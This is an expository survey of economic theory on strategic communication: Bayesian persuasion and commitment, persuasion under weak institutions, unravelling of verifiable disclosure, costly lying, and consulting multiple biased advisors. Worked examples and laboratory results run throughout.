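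The shape of the graph determines how much an advisor should reveal. If the graph sags everywhere between its ends, as in the running example, the string touches it only at the ends and he should reveal everything. If it arches upwards, he should reveal nothing. If he wants the minister to set as high a limit as possible and values each increase equally, the graph is a straight line, and no reporting rule helps or harms him.

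When the decision-maker has only a few actions to choose from, an advisor can nearly always gain something. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that he does if there is some information he would want to share if he had it, and if at her prior she strictly prefers her default action. Under the second condition, slightly bad news does not hurt him, because she still takes the default action. He can therefore offset a small chance of very good news with a large chance of slightly bad news.

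### A ceiling on persuasion

The averaging constraint also limits how often any advisor can succeed. Suppose that a claim has prior probability *p*, and that the decision-maker acts on it only if her posterior reaches a threshold *t*, which is higher than *p*. Let *q* be the chance that she gets there. Her posterior is at least *t* in those cases and at least 0 in all others, so its average is at least *qt*. The average must equal *p*, so

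*q* ≤ *p*/*t*.

The advisor reaches this ceiling if the posterior is always either *t* or 0, as in the prosecutor example, where the ceiling is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

A similar argument limits how often he can persuade her when the claim is false. The claim is false in at most a fraction 1 − *t* of the cases in which she acts. He can therefore persuade her in at most a fraction *p*(1 − *t*) / [*t*(1 − *p*)] of the false cases, which is 3/7 for the prosecutor.

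| Prior | Threshold | Most often she can be persuaded | Most often when the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 2% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 60% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 40% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 33% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 80% | 67% |

An honest advisor would persuade her with probability *p*, so designing the information well multiplies his chance of success by at most 1/*t*. At a threshold of one half, he can double it. A judge who considers a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal has a threshold of 0.9, so the prosecutor can raise his conviction rate only from 30 percent to 33 percent.

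A lower threshold for conviction aligns the judge's preferences more closely with the prosecutor's, but it also leaves her less well informed. If she were willing to convict at a 0.4 probability of guilt, he would incriminate 64 percent of innocent defendants instead of 43 percent, and if she were willing to convict at 0.3, he would not investigate at all. With cheap talk, by contrast, an advisor whose preferences are closer to the decision-maker's generally tells her more.

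The ceiling also applies to advisors who cannot commit. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that an advisor who can commit does at least as well as he would in any other communication game with the same preferences and prior. This result assumes that the judge understands how he produces the evidence, shares his prior and has no other source of information.

### What commitment stands for

When the investigation clears a defendant, the prosecutor would like to report that it incriminated him. If he could misreport the result, his reports would be cheap talk and the judge would acquit everyone. He therefore gains only if something stops him from misreporting.

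The law partly imposes this commitment on prosecutors. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the United States Supreme Court held that a prosecutor violates due process if he fails to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. He will disclose unfavourable evidence voluntarily. The same rule can work against him if he does not control what evidence emerges, because an unexpected witness may help the defence and he would have to disclose that evidence too.

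The rules of medical research can also create this kind of commitment. The major medical journals will consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling any patients, and companies must submit the design of drug trials to the US Food and Drug Administration in advance. A company may still choose a design that favours its product, but it cannot change the design after seeing the data. Organisations also bind themselves through fixed procedures, as when a university department decides in advance what information to gather for a tenure review.

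Kamenica gives a less obvious case, from a 2006 model of traffic policing by Edward Lazear. Three patrol cars each cover one mile of a ten-mile road, and drivers speed on any mile where the chance of meeting a patrol is below one half. If the police choose new miles at random every day, the chance is 0.3 everywhere and drivers speed on all ten miles. If the cars are always in the same three places, drivers slow down only there. But if drivers have learned that the cars are always somewhere on one particular six-mile stretch, the chance on that stretch is 0.5 and they slow down on all six miles. The police therefore prevent speeding on 60 percent of the road, which matches the prosecutor's 60 percent, and they commit to this policy by sticking to a visible pattern.

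The prosecutor also has to stop investigating at the right point, and he has no reason to continue past it. After an incriminating result, the judge would already convict, so further evidence could only hurt the prosecutor's case. After the other result, the defendant is certainly innocent, so there is nothing left to find.

The prosecutor does not even need to promise to publish the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a version in which he sees it in private and may conceal it but not falsify it. If the judge knows which investigation he ran, the possible outcomes are the same as before, because he committed himself when he chose what not to find out. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* considers an advisor who runs experiments and then chooses which outcomes to disclose. In the equilibria constructed there, the advisor discloses a single outcome and keeps to the plan because the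 decision-maker would respond to any unexpected disclosure in a hostile way.

### When commitment sometimes fails

Few real institutions can guarantee that nobody will interfere with a report. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2018), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, assume that the official reporting rule applies with a known probability, which they call the advisor's credibility. Otherwise the advisor sends whatever message he likes, and the decision-maker cannot tell which has happened.

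A prosecutor who can interfere always reports that the defendant is guilty. The judge will still convict as long as no more than 3/7 of innocent defendants are incriminated, whether by the investigation or by interference. Suppose the prosecutor's credibility is 0.8, meaning he can interfere 20 percent of the time. Interference then incriminates 20 percent of innocent defendants. He can reach the 3/7 limit by choosing an official investigation that incriminates 2/7 of the innocent defendants in the remaining cases, so 60 percent of all defendants are still convicted.

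As his credibility falls, the official investigation has to become more accurate. At 4/7 it must be completely accurate. Below 4/7 even a completely accurate investigation cannot offset the interference, and his conviction rate drops from 60 percent to zero. The last column of the table above gives the highest rate of interference at which persuasion still works in each case. With a prior of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.9, persuasion fails if the advisor interferes even 2 percent of the time.

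The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's loss of credibility, because she is right 70 percent of the time with or without it. But a decision-maker with more than two actions may gain. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a politician uses a central bank's reports to attract investment from a foreign firm. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests nothing if it puts the probability of a good economy below 1/4, a small amount if the probability is at least 1/4 but below 3/4, and a large amount if it is 3/4 or higher. The politician's payoffs are 0 from no investment, 1 from a small amount and 2 from a large amount.

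If the bank is fully credible, its best report leaves the firm's belief at 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability. The politician gets 1.5 on average, and the firm's expected profit is 0.25, the same as with no report. If the bank's credibility is only 2/3, it can persuade the firm to make a large investment only if its official reports are completely truthful. The firm then avoids investing in some of the bad cases, so its expected profit rises to 0.33, while the politician's payoff falls to 1.33. With any less credibility, the politician can do no better than have the bank say nothing, which gives him a payoff of 1 and returns the firm's expected profit to 0.25.

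Such collapses can occur in every problem where the advisor stands to gain from persuasion, but a small departure from perfect credibility rarely causes one. It does so only if the outcome the advisor most wants requires the decision-maker to be certain that some state is impossible. In a variant of the example, the firm makes a very large investment, worth 10 to the politician, only if it is sure that the economy is good. A fully credible bank would get him 5 on average by reporting the truth. If there is any chance of interference, the firm can never be sure, and his payoff drops to 1.5.

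### Checking only how often each message appears

An employer can look up how many A grades a university awards but cannot see how it decided on each one. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, study an advisor with this kind of commitment, who can cheat in any way that leaves the overall frequency of each message unchanged. They call a reporting rule *credible* if no such cheating would benefit the advisor, given how the decision-maker responds to the messages.

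Their first example uses the same numbers as the prosecutor example. A dealer sells used cars, of which 30 percent are good, and a buyer will take a car only if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. With full commitment, the dealer would pass every good car and 3/7 of the bad ones and sell 60 percent of her stock. But if a car goes unsold, she would rather it be a good one. If the buyer checks only that 60 percent of cars pass, she can fail all the good cars and pass an equal number of bad ones in their place. She sells as many cars as before and keeps the good ones. The buyer anticipates this and refuses to buy. The same problem arises with every informative rule, so no cars are sold.

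A school has a similar problem if it wants all its students hired but gains more from placing an able student than a weak one. With the same numbers as in the dealer's case, its best reporting rule is also the same. The school could also swap students between grades, but each swap would place a weak student instead of an able one, so its rule is credible and having less commitment does not hurt it. In general, a rule is credible if no rearrangement of the cases among the messages, however many cases it involves, would raise the advisor's total payoff.

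The prosecutor falls between the dealer and the school. He cares only about the number of convictions, so swapping a guilty defendant for an innocent one makes no difference to him. Lin and Liu show that every reporting rule is credible for such an advisor. If the judge can check that 60 percent of investigations incriminate the defendant, the prosecutor needs no other commitment. But because he is only indifferent to cheating, a slight preference could matter. His rule would be as secure as the school's if he slightly preferred to convict the guilty, but it would fail like the dealer's if he found innocent defendants slightly more convenient to convict. Published statistics are therefore a weak safeguard unless we know something about the advisor's motives in individual cases.

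### A laboratory test

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested whether people use commitment as the theory predicts. Their discussion paper (Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego 2019, later revised) describes 24 sessions with 384 students at New York University.

A computer drew a ball from an urn containing one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. The prior probability of red was therefore 1/3, and the threshold for guessing red was 1/2. A sender with full commitment should always report a red ball as red and report a blue ball as red half the time, which would make the receiver guess red two-thirds of the time.

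The sender first chose a reporting rule by moving sliders, and the receiver saw the choice. The sender then learned the colour and could secretly change the rule. The original rule applied with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 percent, depending on the session. Senders could report any colour in half of the sessions, but could only tell the truth or send a blank message in the rest. Each student played 25 rounds with randomly changing partners, and the main analysis uses the last ten.

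Commitment should increase the information conveyed by senders who can lie and reduce the information conveyed by senders who can only withhold the truth. Without commitment, senders who can lie won't be believed at all. Senders who can only withhold the truth have to show a red ball if they lack commitment, because receivers would take a blank message to mean blue. With full commitment, they can commit to sending a blank for every red ball and for half of the blue ones, which has the same effect as misreporting half of the blue balls.

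The experimenters measured information by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfect Bayesian would have made from the sender's messages:

| | 20% commitment | 80% commitment | 100% commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders can lie: predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Senders can lie: observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Senders can only withhold: predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
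| Senders can only withhold: observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Both effects went in the predicted direction. At 80 percent commitment, senders who could lie chose rules with an average correlation of 0.43 in the first stage. Once they knew the colour, they largely abandoned these rules, and the average fell to 0.02. Receivers also took account of commitment. With full commitment, they were 40 percentage points more likely to guess red when the sender's announced rule made red the more likely colour, compared with 6 points at 20 percent commitment.

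The amounts were further from the theory. With full commitment, the two sets of rules should have produced the same correlation, but the observed correlation was 0.77 when senders could not lie and 0.34 when they could. Lizzeri and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness", in which some senders behaved as if they had no commitment. Such a sender says "red" every time if lying is possible and reveals every ball if it is not. Aversion to lying cannot explain the gap, because it would have made the senders who could lie more informative than predicted, and they were less informative.

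How far those senders fell short depends on the measure. A rule that leaves the receiver 49 percent sure of red scores zero on the correlation, although it conveys nearly as much as the optimal rule. On average, the rules chosen under full commitment would have left a Bayesian 53 percent sure of red when the ball was red and 23 percent sure when it was blue, compared with predictions of 50 and 25. These averages combine truthful senders with others who conveyed nothing, so they do not show that the typical sender found the optimal rule. The task may also have been hard to understand. In a simpler design by Aristidou and colleagues, which built part of the equilibrium into the task, senders came close to the predicted strategy on average.

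## Checkable evidence and the cost of lying

In the New York University experiment, senders who could withhold the truth but not lie revealed nearly everything when they had little ability to commit in advance to what they would disclose. Grossman and Milgrom had explained why in 1981.

Suppose the toxicologist has laboratory records that prove θ, the best limit for the minister, and he wants the limit to be as high as possible whatever θ is. He can show her the records or say nothing. If he never showed them, she would learn nothing from his silence and would choose 0.5. But then he would gain by showing them whenever θ is above 0.5, so silence would mean that θ is below 0.5, and she would choose 0.25. He would then also want to show the records when θ is between 0.25 and 0.5, which would lower the limit after silence to 0.125. After ten rounds of this reasoning, she responds to silence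 with a limit below 0.001. Economists call this process *unravelling*. It has no stopping point above zero, because the average of the values he hides is always lower than the highest of them.

In the running example he wants a limit only 0.1 above θ, so he does not always want to look better than he is. If silence gets him a limit of *s*, he prefers it to the truth only when θ is between *s* − 0.2 and *s*. At lower values of θ, *s* is so far above what he wants that he would rather prove the truth. The argument still works, but in smaller steps. If silence gets him 0.5, he is silent when θ is between 0.3 and 0.5, so she lowers the limit to 0.4, then 0.3, and so on towards zero. Her expected loss is then zero, compared with 0.031 under cheap talk, and his is 0.01, the same as if he had bound himself to honesty.

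The toxicologist might try vagueness instead of silence. Mezzetti (2020), in *Manipulative Disclosure*, lets the advisor state any range that contains the true state. The minister can protect herself by assuming that the true state is the lowest point in the range, since an advisor who wants a higher limit would have ruled out the low values if he could. She then sets the limit that matches the true state, and Mezzetti proves that no other outcome is possible. No advisor ends up with a limit below the truth, because he could prove the truth. If an advisor got a limit above it, the minister would have to be averaging his state with a higher one. The advisor in that higher state would then get a limit below the truth, which has already been ruled out.

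Unravelling requires the minister to know the direction of the bias, but not its size. If she doesn't know the direction, it fails. Suppose the toxicologist either knows that θ is 0.4 and wants a limit 0.1 higher, or knows that θ is 0.6 and wants a limit 0.1 lower. In both cases he wants a limit of 0.5. If he reports "between 0.4 and 0.6" in both cases and the minister thinks them equally likely, she chooses 0.5, which is exactly what he wants. Mezzetti proves that when the bias could go either way, some advisors always get exactly the decision they want.

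### When the advisor may have nothing to show

The minister can infer the worst from silence only if she is sure the toxicologist has the records. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that an advisor may have no evidence and no way to prove that he has none. Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed the analysis in 1988.

Suppose the toxicologist has records with probability *q* and otherwise knows nothing about θ. He again wants the highest limit he can get. Let *c* be the limit the minister sets after silence. If he has records, he shows them when θ is above *c* and hides them when it is below. She may therefore be facing a toxicologist without records (probability 1 − *q*, with θ averaging 1/2) or one who is hiding them (probability *qc*, with θ averaging *c*/2). Her best limit is the average over both:

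*c* = [(1 − *q*)/2 + *qc*²/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *qc*].

Multiplying out gives *qc*² + 2(1 − *q*)*c* − (1 − *q*) = 0, and the positive solution is

*c* = √(1 − *q*) / [1 + √(1 − *q*)].

If the toxicologist has evidence half the time, *c* is √2 − 1, or about 0.41, and he withholds any evidence below that. He stays silent 71 percent of the time. In 29 percent of those cases he is hiding something, but the minister cannot tell which. A toxicologist who really has no records is worse off as a result, because he gets a limit of 0.41 instead of 0.5.

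Concealment shrinks slowly as evidence becomes more common. The cut-off is 0.24 at *q* = 0.9 and still 0.09 at *q* = 0.99. In the second case, nine out of ten silences conceal bad news, but the remaining one in ten is enough to keep the limit after silence above zero.

If the advisor has evidence half the time, the minister's expected loss is 0.057. It would be 0.042 even if he always showed what he had, so hiding adds about 0.016. Hiding adds much less if his bias is only 0.1, as in the running example. He then hides his records only when θ is between 0.28 and 0.48, and her expected loss is 0.043. With a mildly biased advisor, most of her loss comes from the times when he has no evidence to show.

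### Whether people are sceptical enough of silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a test of unravelling in a two-player game. The sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to the receiver or shows nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more the closer their guess is to the number, while senders earn more the higher the guess. Every sender has a number to show, so none can be silent for lack of evidence, as in Dye's model. A receiver who follows the unravelling argument to its end should therefore take silence to mean 1.

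Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, so the unravelling was incomplete. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected. How much senders withheld depended strongly on what they thought receivers would do, and their expectations were right on average. The incomplete unravelling therefore seems to be due mainly to the receivers, whose guesses and stated beliefs both suggest that many were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

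Receivers outside a laboratory may rarely get that feedback, because nobody has to reveal the withheld figure afterwards. The unravelling also stops if receivers are even slightly too trusting. If the minister responds to silence with a limit of 0.25 instead of zero, a toxicologist who wants high limits will hide every θ below 0.25, and in those cases the limit will be too high by 0.125 on average.

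The New York University results do not establish how common this problem is, because they measure what a perfect Bayesian would have learned from the senders rather than what the receivers actually learned.

### Checking part of a case

A decision-maker may also lack the time to look at all the evidence. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) ask which of two facts she should check if she can verify only one. In one of their examples, an employer has time to interview only one of a job applicant's two previous employers. Suppose the applicant's performance in each job is independently and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The employer wants to hire him if the two figures add up to at least 1, but he wants the job regardless.

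If she ignores what he says, calls the first employer and hires him if that figure is at least 1/2, she makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. Letting him choose the employer doesn't help if she keeps the same bar. She no longer turns away anyone she should hire, but she hires twice as many people she should turn away. Suppose she raises the bar to *z*. She then makes a mistake with probability

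(1 − *z*)² + (2*z* − 1)²/2,

where the first term covers bad hires and the second covers good applicants who cannot clear the bar in either job. The total is smallest at *z* = 2/3, where it is 1/6.

No other rule does better, even one that uses chance. Glazer and Rubinstein prove this by comparing one applicant she should hire with two she should reject, each of whom matches him in a different job. If she always hires the good applicant when he makes his case, at least one of the other two can sometimes get hired by making the same case. Under any rule, her probabilities of error on the three add up to at least 1. Dividing the square of possible applicants into such trios gives the 1/6.

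The employer does not need to commit to this rule, because she would choose the same bar after hearing from the applicant. If he always offers his better figure, *t*, the other is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *t*, so the chance that the two add up to at least 1 is (2*t* − 1)/*t*. This chance exceeds one half exactly when *t* exceeds 2/3.

Letting the advisor pick the evidence works here because a high figure in either job always counts in his favour. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's cases, a lawyer claims that two witnesses have contradicted each other, and the judge can question only one. She can't learn from one testimony alone whether they agree. Suppose each witness has ten equally likely versions of events. If she accepts the claim without checking, she is wrong 10 percent of the time. She does better if she makes the lawyer state both versions and then questions one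 witness at random. If the testimonies in fact agree, the lawyer has to misreport at least one of them, so she catches him half the time and her error rate falls to 5 percent. Without randomising, she can't get the error rate below 9 percent.

When each fact is persuasive on its own, the decision-maker should set a high bar for evidence and let the advisor choose his best. When the facts matter only in combination, she should get him to commit to a full account before he knows which part she will check. With two facts, at least one of two simple policies (rejecting everybody or checking at random) keeps the probability of error to 1/3 or less, whatever her prior.

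Sometimes the advisor shows a few facts and the decision-maker cannot ask for others. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, give the example of five facts, each equally likely to support the advisor or not. The decision-maker wants to agree if at least three support him, but he can show only two. If she accepts any two supporting facts, she is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases. She can do better by dividing the facts in advance into a group of three and a group of two, and requiring both of his facts to come from the same group. Any three supporting facts must include two from the same group, so he can still persuade her whenever he should. She wrongly agrees in only four cases, when exactly two facts support him and both are in the same group. She cannot improve on this rule by randomizing, because she has no hidden check that could surprise him.

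Both papers measure success only by the listener's errors. *Selected Facts* studies the equilibrium that is best for the speaker, in a model where the listener wants to accept if the facts are good enough on average. It finds that in this equilibrium the speaker does not always reveal the strongest fact in her favour, so the listener must also allow for understatement.

### When lying is possible but costly

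Suppose again that the advisor can misstate the facts, but that lying lowers his payoff. Kartik works out the running example for a loss that grows with the square of the lie's size. If the toxicologist claims ρ when the truth is θ, he loses *k*(ρ − θ)². At *k* = 1, overstating by 0.1 hurts him as much as getting a limit 0.1 away from the one he wants.

Suppose that each state has its own claim and that the minister can work back from the claim to the state. If the toxicologist imitates a slightly higher state, the limit rises towards the one he wants, which is worth 2*b* for each unit of increase. His lie also gets bigger, at a cost of 2*k*(ρ − θ)ρ′, where ρ′ is the rate at which claims rise with the state. He has no reason to imitate anyone only if the two are equal, so

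ρ′ = *b* / [*k*(ρ − θ)].

An advisor in the lowest state has nobody below him to distance himself from, so he tells the truth. Starting from there, the solution satisfies

ρ − θ = (*b*/*k*)(1 − e^(−*k*ρ/*b*)).

The exaggeration starts at zero and levels off just below *b*/*k*. With *b* = 0.1 and *k* = 1, a toxicologist who knows that θ is 0.4 claims 0.5, and the minister sets a limit of 0.4.

At θ = 0.9 the expert would have to claim 1, which leaves no claims for the states above. The pattern breaks down slightly sooner, at 0.86, where he does equally well by keeping to it or by jumping to the highest claim. All the states above 0.86 pool on that claim, and the minister responds with 0.93. Kartik proves that some pooling of this kind is unavoidable at any finite cost of lying, if the expert makes higher claims in higher states and the scale has a top.

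The same equations give the results for other values of *k*:

| Cost of lying, *k* | Claim when θ = 0.4 | Minister learns θ exactly below | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0075 or less | 1 | nowhere | 0.0308 |
| 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.0045 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.000005 |

When lying carries almost no penalty, the toxicologist claims the maximum in every state. He can still convey some information through his wording, because Kartik's model allows many ways of making the same claim. The result is the two-interval equilibrium of cheap talk. At *k* = 0.25 his claims are still greatly inflated, but the minister works out the exact truth in more than three-fifths of states. The size of an exaggeration is therefore a poor guide to how much a listener who expects it can learn.

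The toxicologist also benefits from the cost of lying. At *k* = 1 his expected loss, including that cost, is about 0.019, compared with 0.041 when lying has no cost.

A lying cost also allows advisors to convey some information when they are too biased for cheap talk to work. In this example, cheap talk conveys nothing once *b* reaches 1/4, but with a lying cost some information gets through until *b* reaches *k* + 1/4. At *k* = 1, the toxicologist could want a limit above the top of the scale and still give useful advice.

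Kartik then connects the model to disclosure by letting the advisor stay silent at no cost. He shows that if the advisor always wants the state to seem as high as possible, an equilibrium exists in which the decision-maker interprets silence as the lowest state and the advisor never stays silent. As *k* grows, this equilibrium approaches the full disclosure predicted by the unravelling argument.

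In practice the cost of lying may be hard to separate from the bias. Kartik gives the example of a brokerage analyst whose firm also underwrites the shares he rates. The underwriting business gives him a reason to recommend them, but his pay and future reputation depend partly on his accuracy. The exaggeration depends on the ratio of *b* to *k*, so an investor who sees only that his ratings tend to be too high cannot tell whether he is under strong pressure to promote the shares or has little to lose by being wrong.

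## Consulting more than one advisor

Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001) studies a decision-maker who hears in turn from two experts who know the state but cannot prove what they say. She never gains from consulting both if their biases point in the same direction, but always does if the biases point in opposite directions. Even then, she learns the truth in every state only if the debate allows a rebuttal.

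### Two advisors on one question

Suppose the second advisor is a chemist from another factory, who also knows θ and also wants a higher limit. Consider a state at which the minister's limit jumps from a lower value to a higher one. If both advisors preferred the higher limit there, then just below that state the toxicologist would claim that θ was above it, and the chemist would confirm the claim. The jump can therefore occur only where at least one of them is content with the lower limit. The less biased advisor accepts the lower limit more readily, so the two advisors' reports can be no finer than those he would make alone. If the chemist's bias is 0.2, the minister's expected loss stays at 0.031, as with the toxicologist alone. Adding an advisor with exactly the same bias as the toxicologist, such as a colleague or another copy of the same AI model, does not reduce the loss either.

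Suppose the second advisor is not the chemist but a conservation group's biologist, who wants a limit 0.1 lower than the minister's best. The toxicologist names a figure, and the biologist either agrees or asks for a limit at least 0.2 lower, which the minister then grants. If the figure is true, a cut of 0.2 leaves the limit exactly as far from the one the biologist wants as agreeing does, so he may as well agree. If the toxicologist has overstated θ even slightly, the biologist prefers a cut, and the toxicologist ends up with a lower limit than if he had told the truth.

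This arrangement fails when θ is below 0.2, because no limit is low enough to serve as the biologist's objection. The toxicologist then says only that θ is below 0.2, and the minister sets a limit of 0.1. Her expected loss is 0.2³/12, or 0.0007.

Rebuttal can remove the remaining loss. The toxicologist first says which half of the scale θ lies in. If he says the upper half, he gives the figure and the biologist responds as before. If he says the lower half, the biologist gives the figure, and the toxicologist may agree or ask for at least 0.2 more. This arrangement always leaves room on the scale for an objection. The toxicologist has no reason to claim the lower half falsely, because the biologist could contradict him and name any limit from 0.5 upwards, and the toxicologist could not reply.

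The order of speaking matters. If the toxicologist and the chemist report simultaneously, the minister can adopt the lower of their figures. Neither can then raise the limit by exaggerating alone, so honest reporting by both is an equilibrium, in which her loss is zero. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, prove that such an equilibrium always exists for two perfectly informed advisors biased in the same direction.

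This equilibrium seems implausible, though. If both advisors add 0.1, the toxicologist gets exactly what he wants and the chemist moves closer to what he wants. They don't need an agreement to do this if each thinks the other might occasionally misread the data. Exaggerating does the toxicologist no harm when the chemist's figure is accurate, and helps him when the chemist's figure is too high. Battaglini (1999), in a draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, finds that no plausible fully revealing equilibrium on a single dimension survives even a tiny probability of such errors.

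The toxicologist and the biologist can also reveal everything when they report simultaneously, but only if the minister responds to some disagreements by choosing a limit far from both reports. Suppose the toxicologist says 0.55 and the biologist says 0.50. A limit between 0.50 and 0.70 would reward the toxicologist for lying if θ were 0.50, and a limit between 0.35 and 0.55 would reward the biologist for lying if θ were 0.55. To deter both lies, the minister must choose 0.35 or less, or 0.70 or more, even though both advisors have told her that θ is about a half.

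### Asking each advisor about the other's issue

Suppose the minister must also set a fishing quota for the river. The toxicologist wants the discharge limit 0.1 too high but, like the minister, wants the correct quota. A fishing association's economist wants the quota 0.1 too high but agrees with her about the discharge limit. She can take the toxicologist's advice on the quota and the economist's on the limit. Each man's advice then affects only the issue on which he agrees with her, so he does best to be honest if the other is.

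With a single advisor, an honest report on one issue could affect the decision on another. Here, the toxicologist's report on the quota gives the decision-maker no reason to change the limit, because the economist has already told her the correct one.

The same method works when both advisors have a stake in both issues. Suppose the toxicologist wants the limit and the quota each 0.1 higher than the minister does, while the economist wants the quota 0.1 higher and the limit 0.1 lower. The toxicologist and the minister then want the same difference between the two numbers, and the economist and the minister want the same sum. If the toxicologist reports a difference of 0.3 and the economist a sum of 1.1, the minister sets the limit at 0.7 and the quota at 0.4. Battaglini (2002) proves that full revelation is possible for almost any pair of biases, however large. With squared-error losses,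 the biases only have to point along different lines. A legislature could therefore learn a lot from committees with extreme aims if they are extreme in different ways.

Battaglini's draft opens with the 1977 debate over the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives. Environmental groups presented evidence on health and almost ignored the economy, while their opponents talked mostly about jobs in the car industry. The example fits his construction only loosely. The two sides did divide the issues, but each seems to have spoken about the one it cared about most, whereas the construction relies on each advisor for advice on a matter in which he has no stake.

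### What can go wrong

Battaglini also tested the two-issue equilibrium by supposing that each expert has a small chance of observing a random state instead of the true one. The equilibrium survives because every pair of reports is still consistent with a possible state, so the minister never has to interpret a contradiction. Ordinary measurement error is a bigger problem if the issues are correlated. When the economist can only estimate the right limit, the minister should also use the toxicologist's figure for the quota to estimate the limit. That figure then affects both decisions, which again gives the toxicologist a reason to slant it.

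Collusion is a simpler threat. In the first version of the example, where each advisor is biased on one issue, the toxicologist and the economist each have a loss of 0.01 if both are honest. If the economist adds 0.05 to the limit and the toxicologist adds 0.05 to the quota in return, each advisor's loss falls to 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, while the minister's rises from zero to 0.005. The bargain isn't self-enforcing, because either advisor would do better by accepting the favour and then telling the truth, but advisors who deal with each other regularly may be able to sustain it.

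Ambrus and Takahashi object that real choices have limits. In their example, a policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. Following Battaglini, the policymaker would take the education figure from the right-wing analyst and the military figure from the left-wing one. But if the analysts report 60 percent for education and 50 percent for the military, the total exceeds the budget, so at least one of them has lied. Whether an analyst benefits from lying depends on the budget she chooses after receiving such reports.

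Full revelation is possible if and only if, for every pair of conflicting reports, she has a response that neither analyst would have lied to obtain. In this example, she can respond by spending everything on healthcare, the worst outcome for both analysts, so full revelation is possible however large their biases are. If they instead wanted to move money between education and the military, the worst outcome for one would be the best for the other, and large enough biases would make full revelation impossible. Ambrus and Takahashi show that when biases are very large, full revelation requires a single policy that is worst for both analysts. If the set of possible policies has a smooth boundary, like a disc, no such policy exists unless the biases point in exactly the same direction.

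Full revelation is always possible when the biases are small enough that together they come to no more than half the greatest distance between any two states. But it may depend on the policymaker giving healthcare the whole budget because of a trivial discrepancy between the reports. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore also require, roughly, that two almost identical reports lead to a policy close to both. With two issues and a set of possible states that has a smooth boundary, no fully revealing equilibrium meets this requirement, however small the biases are, unless they have the same direction. Under mild conditions, though, the advisors can still convey some information at any size of bias, as long as their biases are not directly opposed.

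### Whether people can combine the advice

In *Communication with multiple senders*, Vespa and Wilson (2016) tested Battaglini's construction with 249 students at New York University. The state was one point on each of two circles marked in degrees, with 129,600 equally likely combinations. Two senders saw the state, and each recommended a point on each circle. The receiver knew both senders' biases and chose the final points. Circles have no edges, so no pair of recommendations could imply an impossible state.

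Each player earned $20 for an outcome at their ideal point and $8 less for every 45 degrees of distance, with a minimum of $5. After 15 rounds in rotating roles, everyone played five rounds as a receiver, using recommendations recorded earlier from other groups.

In the easiest version, each sender had a bias of 60 degrees on one circle and none on the other. The other versions kept the overall size of the biases about the same but spread them over both circles. In the hardest version, one sender's biases were −45 and +45 degrees, and the other's were both +45 degrees. Full revelation is an equilibrium in every version.

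Vespa and Wilson measured success on a scale where 0 percent means no better than an uninformed choice and 100 percent means exactly right. Receivers averaged 77 percent in the easiest version, 56 percent in an intermediate one and 39 percent in the hardest. They found the exact state in 58 of 240 choices in the easiest version and in 1 of 665 choices in the other two combined.

In the hardest version, suppose the true points are 100 degrees on the first circle and 200 degrees on the second. One sender exaggerates by exactly his bias and recommends 55 and 245, while the other exaggerates by twice his bias and recommends 190 and 290. The average on the first circle is 122.5. On the second circle, the senders have the same bias, but the second sender's recommendation is 45 degrees higher, so he must have exaggerated more. Subtracting half of that difference from 122.5 gives 100. The average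 on the second circle is 267.5, and subtracting half of the 135-degree gap on the first circle gives 200.

Receivers did not make these corrections. When the senders' biases on a circle were opposed, most receivers averaged the two recommendations, giving more weight to the less biased sender's. When the biases agreed, most took the less exaggerated recommendation and subtracted a fixed amount. These rules are sensible for one circle at a time, but receivers did not measurably use what they could learn from one circle about the other.

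Senders also behaved more noisily in the harder versions, but this doesn't explain the whole shortfall. Given the recommendations they received, receivers could have reached 81 percent in the intermediate version and 72 percent in the hardest by combining the circles correctly. Even the best rule that treated the circles separately would have reached 75 and 59 percent. Neither extra practice as a receiver nor a display that combined the two circles in one picture made a substantial difference.

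In practice, the decision-maker should do the rotation before asking the question. If the minister knows that the toxicologist has no stake in the difference between the limit and the quota, she should ask him for that difference instead of asking for both numbers and trying to untangle them afterwards. Vespa and Wilson likewise suggest that framing the issues so that each sender is unbiased on one of them could improve communication.

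### Opponents with evidence

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argued in 1986 that when advisors hold verifiable evidence, competition between them can replace the decision-maker's scepticism. This works if, whenever she is about to choose wrongly, at least one advisor would prefer the choice she would make with full information and can prove the facts that lead to it. She then doesn't need to know the advisors' motives or what to infer from their silence.

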